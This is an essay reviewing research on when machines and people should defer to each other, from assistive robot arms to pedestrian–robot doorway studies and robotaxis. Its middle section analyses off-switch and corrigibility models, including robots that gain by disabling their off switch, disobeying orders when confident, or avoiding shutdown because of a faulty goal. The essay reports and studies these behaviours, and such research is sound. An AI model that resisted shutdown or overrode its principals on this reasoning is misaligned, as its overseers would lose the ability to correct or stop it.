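Participants reported less mental effort and frustration when working with the robot than when working alone. However, they always did the solo task first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues did not compare their robot with one that always led or always followed, so the benefit may have come from having any competent helper.

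### When people choose badly

The main objection is that people may keep control when they perform worse with it, or give it up when they shouldn't. Gopinath and colleagues have the most direct evidence on keeping too much control. Their 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels of help, then adjusted the help to their liking for each of two tasks. In 7 of the 34 cases, people were clearly slower at their chosen setting than at the highest preset level. In 14 cases, they had to switch joystick modes more often than at that level.

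People did not always perform best with the help they preferred, but in most cases they gave up little or no speed. Between the first task and the second, participants with spinal cord injuries, who most needed help, asked for more of it on average and got faster, while uninjured participants asked for less and got slower. Only four participants were injured, too few to show that this pattern is typical.

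People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues describe an experiment with household robots in which participants said they preferred less autonomy, but leaned towards the autonomous robot for bringing biscuits from the kitchen. They still preferred less autonomy for scheduling a doctor's appointment. A control that people can change for each job would allow for this better than a questionnaire filled in at the start.

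Whether someone performs worse may depend on the measure. In a warehouse experiment that Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite, people picked more items when they led the robot and made fewer errors when they followed it. A warehouse company might reasonably care more about errors than about its workers' wish to lead. 6 River Systems argues that letting people set their own pace slows them down, but it has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells robots that direct workers.

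Sometimes the person's choice is worse. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and the robot HERB have to turn a table to carry it out of a room, and HERB's sensor has a clear view of the door. The model defines a person's adaptability as the probability that they switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement. Someone with an adaptability of 0.8 has less than a 1% chance of still insisting on their own plan after three disagreements, compared with 73% for someone with an adaptability of 0.1. A robot that always yielded to force would immediately go along with the stubborn person's worse plan.

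Supporters can reply that it matters who bears the consequences. If a woman takes an extra ten seconds to reach her own cup, she alone loses the time, and she may think the delay worthwhile. When two people depend on the result, as with an order being assembled in a warehouse, one person's wish to lead has to be weighed against the other's interest in getting it right. This gives a robot a good reason to take back the lead in the warehouse that it doesn't have in the woman's kitchen.

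The opposite mistake, giving up control too readily, has received much less attention. In the dial study, people who turned the weight up to 1 lost nothing because the program always had the right target. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues likewise assumed that their robot's decisions were correct. If the program in the dial study had aimed at the wrong object, people using full automation would have had to notice, let go of the joystick and turn the dial down. Trying out each setting beforehand, as Gopinath and colleagues' participants did, helps people find the level of assistance they prefer, but a few successful attempts won't reveal a mistake that happens one time in a hundred.

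## The view that a machine should defer because it is unsure what people want

In the dial study, people could always stop the robot arm by letting go of the joystick. The fifth view starts from a more capable machine, which might be able to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed goal can't reach that goal once it is off, so it has a reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct.

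*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind this view: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those are, and it learns about them from how people behave. An order to stop is then evidence about what people want. Supporters hope that the machine will defer because doing so serves its own goal.

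### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this idea as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action. The person knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

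Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

If the human is a perfect judge of what is good for her, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. She stops only actions that would make her worse off, and the robot doesn't want to carry those out either. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

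Deferring to the human works only because her decision depends on what the action is worth. If a faulty switch turned the robot off at random 40% of the time, leaving the switch connected would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Disabling it would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to disable it.

People make mistakes, of course. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

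0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This beats acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the limit on e falls to 0.05. At 99% confidence it is 0.01. When a bad action loses as much as a good one gains, the limit always equals the robot's own estimate of its chance of being wrong, so the robot defers only to people it expects to err less often than it does. A completely certain robot has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. The robot therefore defers less as it grows more confident, even if its confidence is unjustified.

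A machine should sometimes defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

### Stakes and mistakes

The robot's best choice depends on more than its confidence. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out that choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. It depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting when the harm the person would prevent, on average, is greater than the benefit they would block by mistake.

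Suppose the robot is 95% confident, but a bad action would lose 100 instead of 10. Acting is then worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, so waiting is better if her error rate e is below about 0.34, up from 0.05. Even a confident robot therefore has good reason to defer before an action that could cause great harm, provided it estimates the harm realistically.

The value of waiting also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. If she approves everything, she prevents no harm, so waiting for her is worth the same as acting. If she stops every bad action but also blocks 30% of good ones, the robot should wait when it is 60% confident that its action is good, because waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and acting is worth only 2. At 95% confidence, acting is better, at 9 compared with 6.65 for waiting.

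Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a noisily rational person, who allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

A higher β here means the human makes more mistakes, whereas in the driving model of Fisac and colleagues it means fewer. With β at 5, the human correctly allows an action worth 10 in 88% of cases, but an action worth 1 in only 55%. In the example with values of +10 and −10, the robot that is 60% confident defers if β is below about 25, and the one that is 95% confident defers only if β is below about 3.4.

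If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

σ²S − |μ|C.

C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions reflect the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

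A robot that has no idea what people want is not much use, even though the formula seems to imply that σ should be as large as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how useful a robot would be to customers with different preferences, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait, but also worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

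### Learning how unsure to be

A real robot would have to work out its uncertainty from data. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) presents a version of the game in which the person first sends the robot a list of her preferences. She might report that she prefers a risotto with a butter level of 6.5 to one with 3.5. The robot uses the list to estimate her taste and how sure it can be of that estimate. It then considers a new recipe, and can cook it, stick with the old one or let her decide.

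A person sometimes chooses wrongly between recipes that she likes almost equally. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot will let her decide only if it is uncertain about her taste, though uncertainty may not be enough. They also showed that she has no reason to lie about her preferences, since the robot uses them only to serve her.

They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 preferences, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network might, never deferred. Three others also estimated their uncertainty, by methods of varying accuracy, and all three sometimes deferred. The differences between them were fairly small, so even a rough estimate of uncertainty may be enough to produce some deference.

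Benavoli and colleagues count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This label seems harsh for a robot that adds butter without asking, but the same calculation applies to more serious decisions.

In this model, if asking a person reduces the value of the outcome at all, a robot that is certain what the person wants has no reason to defer, even if the person never errs. An uncertain robot may also act alone if the reduction is large enough. The 95% confident robot in the earlier example gains only 0.5 by waiting for a perfect judge, so it will act alone if asking reduces the value by more than 0.5.

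### When disobedience helps

People usually give a machine many orders, and each one is evidence about what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a supervision model. At each step, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how long it takes and how much it costs. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from the orders.

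Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the order. The autonomy advantage is how much the robot gains, on average, by using its own judgement:

autonomy advantage = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action).

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

Suppose a robot brings a woman coffee or tea every day. It assumes that she always prefers the same drink and that she orders it 80% of the time. If it starts with no idea which drink that is, each order for coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by 4, and each order for tea divides them by 4. After five orders for coffee and then one for tea, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of coffee, so the robot brings her coffee even though she has just asked for tea.

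If its assumptions are right, the robot will eventually follow only the 80% of her orders that match her preference. It will then bring the right drink almost every day, while an obedient robot would bring the wrong drink one day in five.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. This best robot obeys blindly if and only if the person is perfectly rational. When a person makes more mistakes, a robot can gain more in the long run from using its own judgement, but it takes longer to learn what the person wants because their orders are less informative.

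These proofs assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. The woman may simply have wanted tea that day.

### Giving the person the benefit of the doubt

A robot can disobey even its first order. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the woman prefers coffee, because most customers do, and she orders tea. The odds that she prefers coffee fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, so the robot still brings coffee. This is the best choice according to its model, but a customer who gets the wrong drink on the first day may soon get rid of the robot.

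A maximum-likelihood robot ignores what it believed beforehand and picks the preferences that best explain the orders it has received. If a person's first order is for tea, the robot infers that she prefers tea and brings it. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot will follow a noisily rational person's first order if any robot that infers a person's preferences and acts on them would.

The maximum-likelihood robot also depends less on knowing how often people make mistakes. The robot that favours coffee would bring tea if it thought the woman ordered the wrong drink only 5% of the time, because her order for tea would then divide the odds that she wanted coffee by 19. Its choice therefore depends on an error rate it may have wrong. The maximum-likelihood robot brings tea in either case.

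Milli and colleagues simulated this robot with 10 possible actions and 10 features. They drew the person's weights at random at the start of each run and new features for every action at each step. The robot did better than a blindly obedient one and eventually gained as much as possible from its own judgement. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

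### Missing and surplus features

In practice, a robot's list of the features that people care about will probably be incomplete. Suppose a driverless car describes three routes by time and price:

| Route | Minutes | Price | Passes a pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | £2 | No |
| B | 20 | £4 | Yes |
| C | 30 | £6 | No |

The passenger orders route B because she needs to go to the pharmacy, which the car's model does not include. Someone who wants to save time or money should take A, and someone who enjoys long, expensive rides should take C. No weighting of time and price makes B better than both A and C, so the car treats a sensible order as a mistake. If the model included the pharmacy, the car could explain the order and obey it.

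In the simulations, a robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, because the extra features gave it more ways to make sense of an order. It still did better than the robot that followed every order, and eventually learned which features didn't matter. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

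The robot can also check whether its list of features is incomplete. It obeys the first ten orders and calculates how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first it received. Since the maximum-likelihood robot should follow nearly every first order, a low number suggests that features are missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when the list was complete.

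*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates a weakness in this check. A robot's software might mistakenly record a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always perform the bad one. Whenever the person ordered the good action, the order would match the robot's prediction, so the robot would pass the check and then perform the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore orders to stop.

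### When the robot knows more

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person asks an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The program doesn't, but it knows whether its code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

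| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The average result over all four combinations is 1.

They do better if the program runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the program act without asking her half the time, even though it has the same goal as she does and she makes no errors of reasoning.

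The problem disappears if the program can tell her which code it has. She can then make every decision herself, for an average of 2. A program that explains its plans fully therefore has less reason to act alone.

Giving people only some of the information they lack can make the program defer less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code. If the person knows only the first digit of her version number, the program does best to ask about both types. If she knows the full number, it does best to run one type without asking and ask only about the other. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, because her more precise answers about the other type now prevent the only disastrous combination. Letting the program send a few more messages can also make it defer less, if they still can't convey everything it knows.

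It is unclear how often this would happen outside constructed examples, but they undermine the idea that better-informed supervisors will always get more deference. Designers who want a program to ask before every deletion may have to make asking a requirement and accept somewhat worse results.

### Should deference depend on the machine's model?

Supporters think a machine is more likely to keep its off switch if it has its own reason to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot with an earlier proposal by Nate Soares and others for making a machine corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. At best, that proposal made the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, so it had no reason to protect the switch. The robot in the first example, however, would lose 4 by disabling it.

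Critics reply that people most need an off switch when the machine is faulty, and the fault may be in its model of what they want. In one of Carey's examples, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this error values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so nothing the person says can make it choose the safe action or shut down.

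In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6, so the person would be better off without the robot.

Suppose instead that the robot's software always carries out a shutdown order, whatever the rest of the program calculates. She can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This gives 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

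However, a faulty robot that can avoid situations where a human can shut it down will do so. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't help much. If the reward is too large, working robots shut themselves down as well. If the reward exactly makes up for what the robot would lose, even a small benefit from avoiding the switch will lead the robot to avoid it. Carey wants a separate shutdown module, small enough for engineers to verify, in a robot that has some reason to keep the module.

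A robot with no programming errors may also stop needing the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the action's value. Suppose the robot could disable its switch and learn that value for itself, losing 1 unit of value in the process. In the first example this would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is better than asking anyone who errs more than 10% of the time.

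The article *updated deference* takes this further. If a robot can learn what people want by watching them, it will eventually learn all it can and have no more reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned.

Supporters can answer that a robot that has learned what people want no longer needs correcting. The article accepts that this would be true if the robot started with the right range of possibilities, but denies that anyone knows how to write them down. A robot that starts with the wrong range will settle on a wrong goal and then resist correction like any machine with a fixed goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only what that colour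 is.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a model can be broad enough. The simulations with surplus features support making it broader, but their extra features always included the ones that mattered, and a designer cannot be sure of that.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that other assumptions matter too by changing them one at a time. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the person tells the robot to shut down in the first. The robot learns that its proposal was bad, but it may have a better one, so it does nothing for the rest of that round and makes another proposal in the next. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, because "shut down" then means that no other proposal is worth hearing.

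Having the robot ask about one small step at a time could help, because people are more likely to misjudge long plans, but it can also create problems. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be almost useless, and when asking has a downside, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Small steps can also be hard to judge. A reader of the article pointed out that nobody could safely approve an internet message one bit at a time.

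Freedman and Gleave note that most of their disobedient robots pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the person rejected. This is reassuring about robots with a roughly correct model, but Carey's faulty robot does what the person is trying to prevent.

The view also leaves out a person's authority, which is part of why she should get her way. It treats her order as evidence of what she wants, so the machine has a reason to yield only because she knows more about that than it does. If the robot arm became wrongly certain that the woman wanted the full cup, it would have no reason left to let her steer towards the empty one.

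Some researchers have therefore looked for deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to satisfy a person's preferences, and that building such an AI is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept changes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences, and examines when people with limited time should step in.

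*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from Garber and colleagues' game and adds deference as a separate value. The machine has five values, in strict order: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its side effects, and doing its task. They are weighted so that a lower value can't outweigh a higher one. If the whole task can add at most 10 points, for example, and ignoring an order to stop subtracts 100, the machine can't gain by ignoring the order, however sure it is that the person is wrong.

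A machine that puts deference first keeps deferring as it grows more confident, but it gives up the benefits of disobedience that Milli and colleagues describe. It must also know whose orders count. A car designed this way would stop in the middle of a motorway if a toddler told it to, unless its designers had given someone else control of the off switch.

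## Whether people give way to machines

Supporters of fixed rules expect people to give way to a machine when they know it has right-of-way, much as they would for another driver. But in Sequential Chicken, a person yields only because the machine might not, so people should stop giving way to a machine once they learn it always stops.

Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, gives a reason to doubt that people will treat a machine like a human driver. Drivers at a four-way stop wait their turn partly out of respect for whoever got there first. If the other car is self-driving and empty, there is nobody to offend, so a driver has little reason to wait unless police are watching.

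### Meeting a robot at a doorway

Thomas and his supervisor, Richard Vaughan, studied whether people extend this kind of courtesy to a robot. At Simon Fraser University in Canada, 20 people, mostly students, carried a form from a small room to a box in a larger one while a wheeled robot drove the other way. Both then returned. The person started 2 metres from the door on the way out and 4 metres from it on the way back. By custom, whoever reaches a door first goes through first, so the person had right-of-way on the way out and the robot on the way back.

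When the robot found someone in its path, it backed up 15 centimetres and waited. It moved forward again after 2 seconds if it had right-of-way and after 8 if it didn't. If the person came towards it, it backed away further and turned aside, so anyone who kept walking would get through first.

Each person made the round trip five times. On the first trip, they did not know that meeting the robot was part of the experiment. On the second, the experimenter openly steered the robot by remote control, and on the third it drove itself. Before the fourth, the experimenter told them to go first on the way out and to let the robot go first on the way back. Before the fifth, he explained how the robot worked and let them decide who would go first.

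The robot nearly always let people through when they had right-of-way, but people did not reliably do the same for the robot. When nobody told them to give way, five people never did and six always did. Another four gave way only after hearing how the robot worked, and five stopped giving way after hearing this. When the experimenter told people to let the robot through, 85% of them did.

The effect of the explanation is some evidence against the argument that people will cooperate with a machine once they know its rule. Two of the five people who stopped giving way said they did so because of what they had learned, which would have included that the robot backed down. Thomas suggests that the explanation made the robot seem like a mere mechanism, and several people triggered it repeatedly to see if it would react as predicted.

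When people respected the robot's right-of-way, both sides reached their destinations in 14.3 seconds on average, compared with 19.6 seconds when they didn't. The robot needed about 12 seconds alone, so the delay rose from about 2 seconds to nearly 8. This measure counts the robot's time as much as the person's, and Thomas points out that someone who goes out of turn may still arrive sooner.

People were no more likely to give way when they knew that the experimenter was steering. This is some evidence against the idea that people push in because there is nobody to offend. However, four of the six people who always gave way mentioned the robot's right-of-way as a reason to let it through, compared with one of the five who never gave way.

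### A more confident robot

Many participants wanted the robot to show its intentions more clearly, so Thomas redesigned it to work out who had right of way before it reached the door. If the person was closer, the robot pulled over early, on the side away from the person's path. If the robot was closer, it sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. It also signalled changes of plan with coloured lights and chirps. Another 20 students then made the same five trips.

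| | First robot | Redesigned robot |
|---|---|---|
| People who always gave way | 6 | 8 |
| People who sometimes did | 9 | 9 |
| People who never did | 5 | 3 |
| Share of encounters in which people gave way when free to choose | 51% | 65% |
| Average time when they gave way | 14.3 s | 12.8 s |
| Average time when they did not | 19.6 s | 18.7 s |

The rise from 51% to 65% was not statistically significant. The test also treated each person's three free choices as independent, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Even if the improvement is real, it would save less than a second per encounter on average, because a refusal added only about 6 seconds.

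People's reactions varied more than these figures show. One participant who cooperated called the encounter "better than human" because there was no awkward moment over who should go first. But some of the most negative comments came from people who had given way and felt that the robot had forced them to. One person in the first study and three in the second thought a robot should never have right-of-way. One participant said "Having dinner is not like eating food", meaning that a social custom is more than the physical act.

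Thomas calls this reaction Agency Alienation. As the robot behaved more like someone with a social claim to the doorway, some people cooperated more readily and others resented it more. The number of people who resented it rose from one to three, which is too small an increase to show that the redesign was the cause, and average survey ratings hardly changed. But the number of encounters spoiled by errors rose from 5 to 11, and most of these happened when the person and the robot both tried to go first. A company that measured only how often people stepped aside would count those who did so resentfully as successes too.

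### Playing Chicken with a real vehicle

The doorway robot always gave way in the end, so that experiment did not test whether people yield to a machine because it might not yield to them. Soni and Fox tested this with a vehicle that sometimes kept going. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times.

For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second. To match, they slowed the pedestrians to less than a third of normal walking speed by making them step on every floor tile. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go. The researchers told the pedestrians that the vehicle would sometimes let people pass and sometimes try to go first. If the passenger had to stop it to protect a pedestrian, that pedestrian would count as "dead" and fail the crossing.

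Soni and Fox recorded 572 contests, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle were due to reach the same spot at about the same time. The pedestrian slowed immediately in 26% of them and eventually went first in 57%. The 57% is weak evidence of how pushy people are, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. This produces plenty of contests but also pushes the result towards an even split.

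The timing of people's decisions is more informative. Almost nobody had yielded at 4 metres from the crossing point, but almost everybody had by the time they reached it, unless the vehicle had yielded first. The Sequential Chicken model predicts this general pattern. It fits less well in the last metre, where it predicts that only about half of people will yield and nearly everyone did, but few people got that close before either side slowed.

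To make the model fit, Soni and Fox had to assume that people considered a collision no worse than losing 3 seconds. The vehicle's program equated a collision with losing 100 seconds, and the researchers expect a figure in the millions for real traffic. Someone who truly thought a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds would accept a 50% chance of one to save 2 seconds.

The people in this experiment had little reason to fear a crash, because the vehicle took five seconds to move one metre and they knew that the passenger could stop it. The 3 seconds may instead reflect discomfort at having a vehicle so close, as Soni and Fox suggest, or annoyance at failing a crossing. If so, the result supports their idea that a mild penalty can make people yield, but it can't show how people would behave in front of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour.

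The passenger made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three incidents are not many, but the negotiation view predicts this behaviour when people are sure that something will stop the vehicle.

The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it can't establish whether the vehicle's occasional refusal to yield made people slow down. They might have slowed just as often for one that always yielded, out of politeness or because they weren't sure what it would do. Soni and Fox also pooled all 20 crossings, so their results don't show whether people became bolder with practice.

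### Showing an intention and asking for room

People can only respond to what they think a machine is about to do. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, showed 102 people online videos of a robot approaching a doorway the viewer also wanted to use. The robot gave way differently in each of five videos: it stopped abruptly, slowed down gradually, stopped and backed up 10 centimetres, turned away from the door, or turned towards the door twice, like someone waving another person through. The researchers did not tell viewers that all five meant "you first".

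Backing up was the clearest signal. When the robot backed up, 85% of viewers understood that they should go first, compared with 75% when it stopped abruptly. Viewers also trusted the robot more when it backed up than when it only stopped. But the robot was yielding in all five videos, so a viewer who assumed that robots always give way would have been right every time. The percentages therefore don't show how well people can tell a robot that is yielding from one that isn't.

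These results suggest another explanation for what happened in Thomas's first study. Thomas had his robot back up 15 centimetres to signal that it had detected the deadlock, not to give way. But most of Hetherington and colleagues' viewers took an even shorter retreat to mean that they should go first. Some of the people who seemed to ignore the robot's right-of-way may have thought it was letting them through the door first.

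A robot can also ask people to move. In *Out of my way!*, Friedman, Goedicke and colleagues sent one along a taped line at a series of office parties. Guests thought it was driving itself, but a researcher was steering it from a hidden room. When someone stood on the line, the robot blew air at them with a fan. At later parties it also displayed the message "Can you move off the line so I can get through?", and in the last version it added a high-pitched sound based on the words "excuse me".

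People moved in 18% of encounters with the fan alone, 27% with the fan and the message, and 57% with all three. The analysis covered only two people for the fan alone and four for all three, so the differences may reflect who was at the party. Some guests had also met the robot before. The low success rate with the fan alone is still plausible, because people can't tell from a draught what the robot wants. One guest who did understand asked whether they had to move because of it.

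### Delivery robots among the public

People who volunteer for experiments may be unusually patient with robots or unusually keen to test them. Field studies avoid this problem by observing people going about their day. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports on a week of observation in each of two Seoul districts where delivery robots had been running for more than a year. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. When someone was in the way, a robot sounded a horn or played a recording of a woman's voice asking to get past, but it did neither for dogs, boxes or other robots.

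In the busier district, people walked fast and looked straight ahead or at their phones. The robots were only about knee-high, so there were many near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps. At lunchtime the robots kept stopping and honking, and office workers going out to eat complained that the robots were in the way. Some patted them on the way back. Cheon and Shin's paper is mainly about how to study such robots and presents only part of their findings, so it can't show how often people refused to move.

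*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) analysed about 12 hours of video of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton. Most people barely looked at the robots, but the robots got through because people adjusted to them. One passer-by interrupted their journey to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot. Some people interfered with the robots. For example, a pedestrian pulled a robot's antenna, and children blocked a robot while they inspected it.

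People also made room for a robot indoors. For *On Being Guided*, Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) filmed ten robot-led tours of a public gallery. Visitors tapped the robot's screen to start each stage and then stepped out of its way every time, though they sometimes misjudged which way it would go and had to move again. They had a reason to help, because they had asked the robot to lead them. Another visitor, who had not asked, met the robot in a narrow archway and also stepped back out to let it through.

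None of these three studies was designed to measure how often people give way. Marohn recorded pedestrians veering, stopping and changing speed near delivery robots in West Hollywood, California, but made only 25 observations. The studies agree that most people step aside, at least for a small, slow robot, but they don't show that people accept that the robot has right-of-way. Even where the law makes robots yield, as in Florida, a pedestrian may step aside first to avoid being hurt.

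This help takes effort from people who may get nothing from the delivery. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues warn that the work of accommodating robots will grow as robots become more common. Some people can't make way for them at all. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study involving people with mobility disabilities, notes that delivery robots can become obstacles on walkways. A wheelchair user who meets one on a narrow pavement may have no room to go round it and no safe way down the kerb. A robot that waits for people to move can therefore work well for most pedestrians but trap the few who most need it to yield.

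Thomas also sets out why a sceptic might refuse to step aside. A delivery robot has no purposes of its own, and the company that owns it benefits from people's courtesy without having to return it. On this argument, a pedestrian who won't make way already understands the robot's signals, so clearer signals won't change their mind.

### Learning to take advantage

Soni and Fox repeat the prediction that people will learn to push in front of a machine that always stops, but did not test it. The best evidence for it from real traffic is still the minibus trial in France and Greece, where people seemed to change their behaviour over several weeks.

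Experiments with simulated cars could test the prediction, but most have a different purpose. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that in 22 of 31 studies the car could yield or drive on, because participants might otherwise expect it to stop every time and step straight into the road. This precaution is sensible in a study of how people read a car's intentions, but it removes the conditions in which people could learn to exploit a cautious car.

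Some evidence comes from games played for money or points. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are machines, and try to exploit the machines. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and knew whether they were playing with humans or software agents. They cooperated about as much with agents designed to be fair as with other people, but less with agents that always cooperated.

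This is fairly similar to a pedestrian meeting a different car from the same fleet each day, and it suggests that always yielding is a poor way to win cooperation. But agents designed to be selfish also got less cooperation than people did. If the result carries over to the street, a machine that pushed in whenever it could would do no better than a human driver, and probably worse.

The tendency to exploit machines is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with an AI agent than with a human, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. Each person made only one decision, so the study measures people's initial attitudes, not what they learn from later encounters. The difference is still a reason to be cautious about applying results from one country's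 streets to another's.

The Seoul robots seem to count against the prediction, since people were still stepping aside after more than a year. These robots often stopped for pedestrians, so anyone who refused to move could have made one wait. But stepping aside for a slow robot on a pavement takes about a second, so a person gains almost nothing by refusing. Someone at a kerb who makes a car stop may save ten seconds or more. People who block robots at parties or on pavements seem to do it mostly for fun and may lose interest as the robots become familiar, but someone who saves time by stepping in front of a car has the same reason to do it every day.

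A direct test would need two vehicles that look different, one that always yields and one that sometimes goes first when it is safe. The same people would meet both on their way to work for several weeks. If the negotiation view is right, they should start stepping out in front of the first vehicle and keep waiting for the second. If they treat both alike, habit or politeness matters more than the threat, and always stopping puts a cautious vehicle at less of a disadvantage.

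## What robotaxis show about caution and assertiveness

Nobody has run that two-vehicle test, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has changed how its whole fleet drives on public streets. The reporter Katherine Bindley told NPR in *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to always let the human go first. During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that the cars no longer always did this.

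### From polite to "confidently assertive"

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, Wall Street Journal, 2025) gives examples of assertive driving. At a wide four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Two others changed lanes together in a tunnel. A Waymo began to accelerate just after a man on a crosswalk had cleared the front of the car. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn, and a remote operator apologised through the car's speaker.

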